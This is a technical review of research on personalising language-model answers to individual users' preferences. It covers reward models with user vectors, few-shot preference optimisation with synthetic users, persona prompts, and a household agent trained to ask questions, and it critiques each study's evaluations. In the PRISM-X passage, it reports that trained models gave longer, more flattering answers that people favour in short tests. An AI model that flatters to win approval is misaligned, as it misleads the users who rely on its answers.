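Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mostly on simulated people. For a dataset called Attributes, they defined seven ways answers can differ, including length, formality and humour. GPT-4o played 84 users, each with preferences on two of the seven, and every user judged the same 100 pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF on held-out users and pairs with two earlier methods, Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning and PAL, which scores an answer by its distance from a user's ideal point.

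| Answers from the new user | PReF | Variational preference learning | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in the caption but AUC, an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 50%, in the text. Most of PReF's improvement came in the first ten answers. A reward model trained only on one person's answers needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance.

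The Attributes dataset can't test the assumption behind PReF, because its simulated users differ in a few respects by design. GPT-4's labels for the main directions that the base functions had learned included formality and conciseness, which shows that the method can recover differences built into the data.

PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to real life. About 1,500 participants from many countries talked to language models and rated the answers. They also described their values and wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction for how they would like an assistant to behave. PReF needs a table in which users' judgements overlap, but the participants did not judge the same answers. GPT-4o therefore generated new judgements from the participants' profiles, 50 for each of 2,262 pairs of answers, which filled about 3% of the table.

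After learning from ten answers by a simulated participant, PReF produced replies that beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time, compared with 62% for replies that followed the participant's own system prompt. The comparison favours PReF, because language models both gave the answers it learned from and judged the replies. PReF could therefore do well on this test by predicting GPT-4o's impression of a person, even if it predicts the person's actual preferences badly.

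Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, though their chart of individual results shows only 25. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 prompts were for learning the volunteer's preferences and the last 15 for testing the result, but the volunteers did not know this. The study used the base functions from Attributes. In the test, one answer was GPT-4o's default reply, and the other was a revision of it. GPT-4o wrote many revisions, each in a randomly chosen pair of styles, and PReF selected the one that scored highest for the volunteer.

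The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The paper's abstract reports this result beside a claim of ten answers per user, but the volunteers each gave 15.

Comparison with the default reply does not show how much of the 67% came from knowing the volunteer. Some of it may have come from revision itself, since every personalised answer was a revision and every default answer was a first draft, or from styles that please almost everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues did not include a revision selected for a different volunteer or for the average volunteer, either of which could have helped separate these effects.

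### A distribution over possible users

PReF solves a small regression for each new user. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses a neural network called an encoder. The encoder takes all of a user's comparisons at once and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a user vector, z. These describe a normal distribution over the users who might have made those choices. The reward model takes z as an additional input, and z can affect the score in any way the network can learn, whereas PReF's λ only sets the weights in a sum.

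For a user with comparisons D, training maximises this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big] \; - \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

The encoder produces the distribution q, and the prior p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term is high when user vectors drawn from q predict the user's choices well. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior. Subtracting it keeps q close to the prior unless a larger difference improves predictions enough to offset the penalty.

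The spread of q can also help decide which questions to ask. Poddar and colleagues chose sets of comparisons whose answers should give the most information about z, and in a simulated control task this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. They also tested a simulated kitchen robot that had to infer whether a user sorts objects by function or by material.

For text, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. A small GPT-2 reward model with user vectors predicted the users' choices 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a shared reward model. But they had removed the pairs on which the two types of user agreed, so a model that could not tell the users apart was unlikely to do better than chance. Real users agree on many pairs, so user vectors have less room to improve on a shared model.

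The size of the rewards was also a problem. Comparisons depend only on the gap between two scores, and a handful of them provides little information even about that gap. If a user picks the shorter answer five times out of five, a gap of 3 fits the choices better than a gap of 1, and a gap of 30 fits better still. Only inconsistent choices would limit the estimate, but inconsistency could come from haste as easily as from a weak preference, so the scale can't be used to tell how much someone cares.

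Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. These differences don't matter when a system ranks answers for one person, but when it trains a single policy for everyone, users with large rewards can outweigh the others. To fix this, they replace an output's raw score with its average probability of beating other outputs in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. In PReF, the penalty on large weights limits the scale. The value of 0.40 in the example depends on β as much as on the user's choice.

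### When the user vector stops carrying information

The freedom that variational preference learning gives the reward model also lets it ignore the user. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how this failure, called posterior collapse, happens. The reward model receives the full text of the request and the answer, while the user vectors are unstable early in training, so it learns to predict without them. The encoder's best output is then the prior for every user, because this reduces the divergence to zero.

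Kim and Kim tested the method on data with four types of simulated user, using two sizes of Llama 3 model, and it collapsed at every setting they tried. It correctly predicted 57% of choices, the same as a shared reward model. A company that deployed such a system would collect its users' answers and compute a vector for each user, but the vectors would have no effect.

Kim and Kim diagnosed the problem by inventing an opposite for each user, someone who made the reverse choice in every comparison. When the encoder worked, the opposite user's vector had a mean with the reverse sign and the same variance. When it had collapsed, both users got the same output. Kim and Kim turned this symmetry into an additional loss for training:

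$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the mean of the user vector, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and η balances the two parts of the loss. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions (cosine −1) and the two log-variances point in the same direction (cosine 1). PReF has this symmetry automatically, because reversing every answer in its regression changes λ to −λ and leaves the Hessian unchanged.

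Kim and Kim also used a more flexible distribution of user vectors, and let a vector influence the score more when it contained a clear signal. The full method never collapsed in their tests. With four user types, it predicted about 62% of choices correctly, and training took less than 2% longer. With two types, the gain was only about one percentage point. All the users were simulated, and each user's preferences followed GPT-4's ratings of a single quality, such as truthfulness. The results therefore do not show how well the method would separate real people.

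### Small gains with real people

*One Adapts to Any* tested personal reward models on PRISM's original human judgements. Its own method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses a weighted sum like PReF's but starts the weights from values trained by MAML. It adjusts a new user's weights slightly from those values, whereas PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero.

Training also gives more weight to users whose choices are hard to predict. The weight of a user with prediction loss L is proportional to σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss and γ sets how sharply the weight rises. A user at the median gets half the maximum weight, and a user far above it gets close to the maximum.

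The PRISM test covered 1,287 participants. Half served as new users, each with about three conversations for adaptation and three for testing. A second test used Reddit TLDR, a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each new user in that test supplied 50 comparisons. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices correctly. LoRe is a 2025 method that, like PReF, learns shared base functions and a set of weights for each user.

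| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

These gains are far smaller than those with simulated users. On PRISM, a reward model with no information about the individual did better than LoRe and slightly better than the variational method. Meta Reward Modeling beat that non-personalized model by less than a point, but its accuracy fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's, without its trained starting point. With so few answers, a personal model seems to mostly need protection from overfitting.

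*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried to get more evidence about each user from answers that nobody has judged. An unjudged answer has no paired answer to compare it with. The system therefore has to determine whether the answer's score is high or low for this user, and comparisons do not establish that. For example, a reward model could give the preferred and rejected answers scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It would rank both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt would score far above the preferred answer to the second.

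PerSPL discourages this with a penalty on the squared average of each pair's two scores. In the example, centring the pairs completely would turn both into 0.5 and −0.5. The system then works as follows:

1. It fits a rising curve to the user's comparisons, which converts any score into an estimated probability that the user would favour the answer.
2. It labels unjudged answers as liked or disliked where the estimate is confident, and leaves out the rest.
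3. It trains a new reward model on the real and the estimated judgements together, and repeats the process.

For the users in the training data, adding estimated judgements raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring but reduced it by 3 to 6.5 points without centring.

The most relevant test used 38 real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With 12 comparisons from each new user, PerSPL predicted 81.0% of choices, against 78.1% for a shared reward model and 78.4% for LoRe. Meta Reward Modeling predicted 77.2%, less than the shared model, which casts doubt on the small advantage it showed over a shared model elsewhere. Only 19 of the people were new users, and PerSPL's result typically varied by more than two points between runs. The variational method scored 62%, but Xu and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, while the shared model, LoRe and PerSPL all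 used text representations from a much larger Llama model.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, skip the reward model and use the user vector to change the language model itself. Their method, LatentPersonal, learns from one to eight examples of responses that suit the user, which contain more information than the same number of comparisons. An encoder turns the examples into a vector z, and z modifies a small add-on to the language model's weights:

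$$\Delta W = B\,\text{diag}(z)\,A$$

All users have the same matrices A and B, and each number in z strengthens or weakens one shared direction of change. With a single example, computing z took about 0.02 seconds, while training a separate add-on for the user took 0.37 seconds.

On PRISM, LatentPersonal scored 4.28 for personalised content after one example, while placing the example in the prompt scored 4.11. After eight examples, prompting scored slightly higher, with 5.84 to LatentPersonal's 5.79. On another dataset, Chen and colleagues replaced a user's vector with another user's or with the population average, a kind of control that PReF's human study lacked. Personalisation got worse, which is good evidence that the vectors contained information about particular users.

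### People who differ in unexpected ways

All these methods assume that a short list of numbers can describe a person's taste. When that is false for someone, further answers may not help. If the manager's real concern is the total in the first line, as in the earlier example, and no base function measures this, the regression will attribute her choices to length. PReF's questions deliberately vary only the properties that its base functions measure, so they will vary the position of the total only by accident. Each answer still adds to the Hessian, and the estimate looks more certain while remaining wrong. (Asking her in ordinary language what she liked might reveal the answer at once.)

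The SVD determines which differences get a base function, and it ranks patterns by how much of the table they explain. A taste shared by ten users in a thousand explains roughly a fiftieth as much as an equally strong taste shared by five hundred, so the method is likely to discard it. Such a system therefore serves people badly if they have rare tastes or come from groups that the training data barely includes. In PReF's human study, some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may have contained nothing that mattered to the indifferent volunteers.

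The number of base functions needed to represent people's preferences is still unclear. In the simulated PRISM data, PReF gained little from using more than six. But GPT-4o made those judgements from written profiles, so that number may fit GPT-4o's portrayals of people better than it fits real people. With PRISM's human judgements, Meta Reward Modeling gained almost nothing from using more than two base functions. Two may be enough, or three conversations per person may be too few to estimate more than two weights. Testing these explanations would require many real people to judge the same answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues call collecting such a dataset an important goal.

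Average accuracy can hide users whose choices the model predicts poorly. For the worst-served tenth of new users in PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving extra weight to hard-to-predict users hardly helped, since accuracy without it was 37.2%. Much of this low accuracy may be due to chance. If each user had ten test comparisons and the model were 65% accurate for every user, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. Accuracy also dropped sharply for the hardest users on Reddit TLDR, but chance explains less of that drop because each annotator had almost 1,900 test comparisons on average.

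## A language model that reads a user's past choices in its prompt

PReF and variational preference learning both turn a user's choices into a short list of numbers. A language model can also read the choices directly. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt before the new request, and the model writes an answer for that user. For the manager, the prompt would contain earlier pairs of drafts, her choice from each pair, and then the request for this week's report.

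Without special training, language models often make poor use of a user's past choices, as the flight test showed. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) provides that training, using more than a million judgements by simulated people.

### Treating each user as a task

FSPO is a form of meta-learning in which every user is a separate task. At each training step, the program picks a user, puts up to eight of that user's comparisons in the prompt, and tests the model on another comparison by the same user. The objective is

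$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{i}\, \mathbb{E}_{D,\,(x, y_w, y_l)} \big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_w, y_l \mid D, x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, i is the user, and D is the set of comparisons in the prompt. The held-out comparison consists of the request x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l. The program draws a new D each time it returns to a user, so the model can't rely on one particular set of examples.

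Unlike Hejna and Sadigh's reward model, an FSPO model adapts to each newcomer without any change to its weights.

The loss L can be DPO's, but Singh and colleagues mostly use IPO, a variant published in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid D, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid D, x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid D, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid D, x)}$$

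The quantity h, which also appears in DPO's loss, measures how much more the probability of the preferred answer has risen during training than that of the rejected one. IPO trains h toward a target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, at which training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by about 148. Singh and colleagues recommend β = 0.005, for a target of 100. This target is less extreme than it sounds because h is a sum over every word of two long answers.

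IPO's target matters most when users all agree. If ten users with similar histories prefer the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, just as the weights in PReF's regression would grow without limit if it had no penalty. IPO's loss rises once h passes the target. If only eight of the ten users agree, the best h under IPO is 60% of the target. The choice of loss made little difference in Singh and colleagues' tests.

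### A description written before the answer

As an optional step, the model writes a description of the user from the choices in the prompt, then answers the request using both the choices and the description. Singh and colleagues call this step user description rationalisation, or RAT.

Training for this step depends on synthetic users, because each of them has a true description. The model writes several descriptions of a user, and the program marks the one closest in meaning to the true description as preferred. The loss is the same as for answers. Written descriptions are also practical, because language models already have a lot of training in following instructions in ordinary language, and a system can store a description and reuse it for later requests.

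One synthetic user was a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who valued long-term financial security and liked dark humour. When she asked about volunteering, the model inferred from her choices that she cared more about nature, human connection and personal growth than about material possessions, and it suggested community gardens and conservation work. Singh and colleagues consider this a match with the true description. The inferred description captures her interest in new experiences and well-being, but it leaves out the travel blog and the humour, and it seems to get her attitude to money wrong.

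The model was unlikely to do much better, because eight choices can distinguish at most 256 users and this dataset contained 1,500. However, the requests in the prompt can also provide information about the user. Some questions in the dataset relate to one trait, such as those about retirement or breast cancer screening, so they may reveal a user's age or sex regardless of the user's choices.

### A million judgements from invented users

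Singh and colleagues created about 1.38 million comparisons, nearly a million of them for training and development, for three kinds of task:

- In Reviews, users want reviews of films, shows and books that are positive or negative, and short or long.
- In ELIX, which stands for "Explain Like I'm X", users want explanations suited to their education. The easy version has five levels, from elementary school to expert. The hard version has 550 users who may know a lot about one subject and little about another.
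- In Roleplay, 1,500 users with different ages, genders and home regions ask everyday questions, for example about cooking or travel.

The answers had to differ enough for a choice between them to be informative. Ten answers to the same question from Llama 3.2 3B, the small open model that Singh and colleagues trained, had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same meaning. So for Roleplay they first asked for several viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. For example, advice on learning to cook could recommend online videos, a recipe book or a class. Asking for viewpoints first lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several different models lowered it to 0.71.

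A language model then judged which answer each user would prefer. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Singh and colleagues discarded pairs on which its judgment changed. Many of the user descriptions were too vague for the model to judge consistently. If a description didn't mention food, the model might choose a vegan cake for a user in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next.

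To fix this, GPT-4o went through a set of comparisons for each user and labelled the pairs where the user's description settled the choice. For the rest, it picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead a later judge to the same answer. These random picks also give users tastes that a language model would not have guessed from their age or country.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect by asking GPT-4o for the same judgement repeatedly and calculating the entropy of its answers. For a choice between two options, the entropy is 0.69 nats if the model picks each option half the time and zero if it always gives the same answer. Refining the descriptions reduced the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly equivalent to GPT-4o giving its more common answer 97% of the time instead of 66%.

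They also checked how often users disagreed with one another, and regenerated data when the disagreement was too high.

This work is meant to prevent the model from learning shortcuts. If every user preferred the same answers, the model could predict the held-out choice without reading the earlier ones, much as the collapsed reward models in Kim and Kim's experiments ignored the user vector. Varied preferences remove that shortcut, but if users chose at random, their earlier choices would predict nothing and the model would again learn to ignore them. Consistent descriptions make the choices in the prompt informative, and overlap between users lets the model apply what it learns from one user to another.

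The hope that a model trained on synthetic users will also work for real people comes from robotics. Engineers often train a robot in thousands of simulations with randomly varied properties, so that the real world falls within the range covered in training. Similarly, a real person might resemble a mixture of synthetic users.

Singh and colleagues call both variety and structure crucial for this transfer. Their experiments show that the dataset has both, but they did not test how much worse a model would do if trained on data that lacked one of them.

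### Results with synthetic users

In these tests, GPT-4o read a synthetic user's true description and chose between two answers, one of them from the original Llama model with no information about the user. On Reviews, FSPO won 80.4% of the time with eight of the user's past choices in the prompt. For combinations of tastes missing from the training data, such as short and negative, it won 73.6% of the time. The written description raised these win rates to 92.3% and 84.6%.

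On the easy version of ELIX, FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons, but the untrained model already won 92.4% when it had the user's choices in its prompt. The difference was larger on the hard version, where FSPO won 91.8% and the untrained model 81.4%.

Roleplay is the most informative of the three because Singh and colleagues also tested a model that was trained with IPO on everyone's pooled choices and was given no information about the individual user.

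| Method on Roleplay | Information about the user | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | True description | 90.9% |
| FSPO with written description | Past choices | 90.3% |
| FSPO | Past choices | 82.6% |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO) | None | 72.4% |
| Variational preference learning | Past choices | 67.3% |
| Original model | Past choices | 63.2% |
| Supervised training | Past choices | 62.8% |

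Most of FSPO's advantage over the original model was therefore available without personalisation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates against the original model of 82.6% for FSPO and 72.4% for the unpersonalised model imply that FSPO would beat the unpersonalised model about 64% of the time. Personalisation does help, but much less than a reader might infer from the 82.6% win rate.

FSPO needed all eight choices in the prompt to do better than ordinary training with no choices. It won 65.7% of the time with one choice, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four.

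The result for the written description needs more caution because training rewarded the model for guessing the true description, and the judge then used that same description to pick the winner. An answer that openly caters to the described traits may do better with this kind of judge than with the actual person.

### Fifty people and a missing comparison

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people for the human study through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. The Roleplay model used these choices to answer 11 more questions, and the participant compared its answers with those of another model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers told the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers.

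Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's in 68.2% of comparisons, and to those of a model with supervised training on the synthetic dataset in 72.3%. The significance test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made 11. The result is unlikely to depend on that assumption, because both percentages are so far above 50%.

The study doesn't show that people preferred FSPO's answers because they were personalised, since general improvement from preference training could in principle explain the whole human result. FSPO had preference training on the synthetic dataset, and the two models it was compared with did not. In the test with synthetic users, a model given ordinary preference training, with no information about the user, won 72.4% of comparisons against the same original model, more than the 68.2% FSPO won with real users.

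Singh and colleagues could have compared FSPO with the ordinary IPO model, or with FSPO given another person's nine choices. The second comparison looks especially easy to add. Their diagram of the study indicates that they generated answers in advance for all 512 possible sets of nine choices, so the answers for a person with the opposite tastes should already have existed.

Singh and colleagues compared FSPO with ordinary IPO training on real people's choices from PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices and IPO predicted 61.7%. This 21-point gap is hard to reconcile with the other results on PRISM. Meta Reward Modeling, for example, beat a shared reward model by less than one point. PRISM participants often rated four answers to the same prompt, which produces six overlapping comparisons. If the model's prompt shows that a user preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer that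 the user preferred A to C without learning anything about the user's taste. Singh and colleagues do not report whether comparisons from the same conversation could appear in both the model's prompt and the held-out choices.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the kind of human comparison that the FSPO study lacked. They brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which:

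- the original Llama 3.1 8B model
- the same model after DPO on all participants' ratings together
- the same model after a personal form of DPO, which learns a user vector for each participant and places it ahead of the prompt
- a model with a written account of the participant in its prompt, based on demographic data alone or also on a summary of past choices.

Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but personalized training was only slightly better than training on everyone's ratings. The trained models also gave longer and more flattering answers, which people tend to favor in short tests.

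This is only an indirect test of FSPO, because the personal model stored each user's tastes in a vector instead of reading examples, and it learned from two-year-old ratings of answers limited to 50 words. But the personal model had about 45 ratings per person, five times as many as FSPO had in its human study. If personal tastes made a large difference to which answers people prefer, some of that difference should have appeared in the results.

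Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants far less than people agree with themselves. Simulated participants may therefore be good enough to show that one training method beats another overall, but give a poor estimate of how well it fits any particular person. In support of this concern, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, reports that real users found errors that language-model judges had missed.

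### Whether stronger models need the training

FSPO's training might mainly make up for the weakness of a model with three billion parameters. A larger model might infer a user's tastes from the same prompt with no extra training. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested a careful version of this idea on real users, most of whom supplied between 5 and 15 comparisons. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and builds a prompt for each user:

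1. The model guesses which answer the user preferred in a past comparison and explains why. The system keeps the explanation only if the guess was right. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
2. From these explanations, the model writes a persona, a short description of the user.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system searches in the same way for the past choices that best predict the others, and adds them to the prompt as examples.

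A comparison doesn't include the user's reason for a choice, but checking possible explanations against held-out choices helps to supply it. This method doesn't require a true description of the user, so it can work with real users from the start.

Ryan and colleagues tested this approach on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B predicted their choices correctly.

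| Information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Running notes, as in a chatbot's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| No prompt: reward model trained on many users' choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |

With this model, all of the improvement came from the past choices and none from the persona, whereas FSPO gained a lot from written descriptions of synthetic users. One reason may be that the personas were rather generic. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of them as strongly matching what their own user had asked for in an AI system, compared with 46 to 47% when personas were paired with a random user. Smaller models benefited from personas in some tests.

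The last row shows a reward model trained on data from many users, with no information about the individual. It did better than every prompting method, and even a version with three billion parameters scored 69.0% and 61.7%. Adding personas to the 70B reward model raised its accuracy by less than a point. The benchmark puts prompted models at a disadvantage, because Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. Still, general knowledge of what a platform's users like was more useful for prediction than a few of the individual's own choices.

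Newer models gave mixed results. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 68.1% of choices with no information about the user and 66.4% with the prompt from Ryan and colleagues. On PRISM, the prompt raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8%. The Chatbot Arena data are public, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

These tests require a model both to work out what a user likes and to act on it. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests only the second task by giving the model a full description of the user. In each of 8,298 cases, the model chooses the more suitable of two answers. Nine human evaluators judged which answer suited the described user better, so the benchmark measures how often the model agrees with outsiders about what suits an invented person.

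The best model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly 80% of the time, and the leading models scored around 70% on the hardest cases, where the evaluators also often disagreed. Larger models did better, with Qwen2.5 scoring 71.4% at 7 billion parameters and 77.6% at 32 billion. Models trained for long reasoning did no better than ordinary chat models. Training helped small models most clearly on easy cases. Training on 10,000 comparisons between personalised and generic answers, along with some general data, raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 70.1% to 88.7% on easy questions written for a particular user, but only from 57.6% to 64.8% on the hard ones.

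Performance dropped when the models had to find the relevant facts themselves. When they were given passages retrieved from the user's past reading instead of a description of the user, they mostly did no better than with no information. For example, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing, and the system retrieved notes about a weight-loss diet but nothing about where the user lived. The human evaluators also penalised answers that used too much of the description. They rejected a film recommendation that mentioned the user's bicycle, physics notebook and game sketches. A judge looking only for signs of personalisation could easily reward such an answer.

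*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found the same weakness in stronger models. Versions of GPT-5 were right only 40 to 55% of the time when they had to use past conversations to infer preferences that users had never stated. Across all the models tested, accuracy fell when a user's preferences went against stereotypes, which suggests that the models relied on them. OpenAI has since replaced these versions of GPT-5, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

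If inferring the preference is the harder part, developers can train a model for that part alone. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to summarise a user's preferences and gives the summary to another model, which writes the answers. It rewards a summary for helping the second model tell the user's preferred answers from the rejected ones. POPI can therefore learn from choices alone, while FSPO's reward compares a description with the true one, which isn't available for real users.

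The summaries also shorten the prompt. Eight comparisons between 250-word answers add about 4,000 words to every prompt, and POPI reduced the added text up to tenfold. Because the summaries are in ordinary language, they generally improved answers from commercial models whose weights the researchers could not change. A small trained model can therefore infer a user's preferences for a much stronger one that has had no such training.

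## A household assistant that asks before it acts

An agent that works in ordinary language can ask the user a question partway through a task and use the answer to change how it finishes. This matters when someone tells a robot to make an omelette but forgets to say that she can't eat dairy. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of requests that omit such details and trained a language model to ask about them.

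### Breakfast for sixteen simulated users

In each of ADAPT's eight tasks, the agent has to make a breakfast, such as an omelette or cereal with coffee. The house exists only as text. The agent starts with a list of rooms and furniture and has to search for the food among about 160 movable objects, which often include several kinds of milk, tea and bread. It acts by writing commands, such as one to pour milk into a bowl, and the simulator reports what happened or why the command failed. The agent can also use the command "Ask", followed by any question.

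A language model simulates each of the 16 users from a written list of 10 to 19 preferences, of which an average of 5.5 apply to a given breakfast. One user wants milk in the bowl before the cereal, and his coffee before any food. Another wants fruit added before nuts, nuts before granola, and coffee from the espresso machine if the house has one.

Patel and colleagues wrote a small program for each preference that checks the record of the agent's actions to determine whether the agent satisfied the preference, violated it, or did a task it didn't apply to. The score is the share of applicable preferences that the agent satisfied. If the request includes tea and the agent never makes any, all the tea preferences count as violated, so the score measures the agent's ability to do the task as well as its attention to the user's preferences. Unlike FSPO's tests with synthetic users, the score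 does not depend on a language model's evaluation.

### Teaching a model to ask

Llama 3.1 70B follows a user's preferences much better when it can read them. A student without the list can't simply copy a teacher that has it, because nothing the student can see explains the teacher's choices. Patel and colleagues' training method, Reflection-DPO, turns some of these unexplained choices into questions:

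1. The student prepares breakfasts for 12 of the users without knowing what they like.
2. At every step, the teacher, which is the same model with the user's preferences in its prompt, names the action it would take in the student's place.
3. Where the two actions differ, the student sees both, together with the teacher's reason, and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
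4. The system checks whether the question helps. It calculates how much more probable the teacher's action a_t becomes for the student when the question q joins the history x:

$$\Delta_q = P(a_t \mid x, q) - P(a_t \mid x)$$

5. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the preferred action of a training pair. Otherwise the teacher's action does, unless the student finds it far less likely than its own, in which case the system drops the step. (If the student already rates the teacher's action as more probable than its own, the system uses that action and no question.)
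6. DPO trains the student on these pairs, with the student's original action always as the rejected one.

Step 4 is necessary because the student tends to write a question even when it already has the information it needs. But as printed, the formula adds the question without the user's reply, so it may reward a question for raising the right subject as much as for what the answer would reveal. A question was the preferred action in about 37% of the roughly 5,000 training examples.

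### Too few questions, and answers put to poor use

The table shows the results for users who were not in the training data. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to write out its reasoning before each action.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
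| Untrained model, asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO outscored ReAct by 6.1 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as 6.1%. It scored almost as high for unseen users as for those in training (44.1%), presumably because the training teaches it to ask questions and teaches it little about any one person.

The untrained model and ReAct asked two or three questions when five or six preferences applied, and about as many when few did. Reflection-DPO asked more questions when more preferences applied. It also asked follow-up questions, such as which nuts a user wanted after learning that he wanted nuts.

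Asking more questions has limits. The model that asked before every action sometimes asked about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Correct answers from the user also don't guarantee that the model will follow their preferences, at least for this 2024 model. The teacher already had all the information it needed but still missed about a third of the preferences. For example, it would fetch the butter and toast the bread, but not butter the toast.

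Patel and colleagues also tested the training with parts removed. Without the reflection step, the student learned only from the teacher's actions. It asked about one question per breakfast and satisfied 16.5% of preferences, well below the untrained model that never asks. It had probably learned to act on information it didn't have. The flight-booking models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments had a milder version of this problem when they trained on an assistant that was always right. When Patel and colleagues replaced DPO with ordinary imitation of the preferred actions, the student satisfied 34.9% of preferences, hardly better than with no training, which they attribute to overfitting.

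The 6.1-point improvement over ReAct looks small for the seven extra questions it took. With 5.5 preferences per breakfast, it amounts to about a third of a preference. Training never penalised questions, so it gave the model no incentive to ask fewer.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a user wants dairy milk with his cereal and a 30% chance that he wants oat milk. The wrong milk ruins the bowl, a loss of 10 units, and each interruption is a loss of 1 unit. If the agent pours dairy without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. A truthful answer would reduce the expected loss to the 1 unit from the interruption, so the agent should ask.

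The agent is also 70% sure that he wants the cereal in the bowl before the milk. The loss from getting the order wrong is only 2, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question. The agent should therefore guess, even though it is no more certain than it was about the milk.

With p for the probability of the likelier preference, L for the loss from a wrong act and c for the cost of asking, a question pays when

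$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The break-even point for asking about the milk is 90%, and for asking about the order it is 50%. The likelier of two options always has a probability of at least 50%, so it is never worth asking about the order on its own.

This result changes if the agent is bad at following answers. If it still serves the wrong milk one time in five after hearing the answer, the expected loss after asking is 2. The question then reduces the expected loss by only 1, which equals the penalty for asking. Such an agent should therefore ask less, and training it to ask more helps only if it also learns to follow the answers better.

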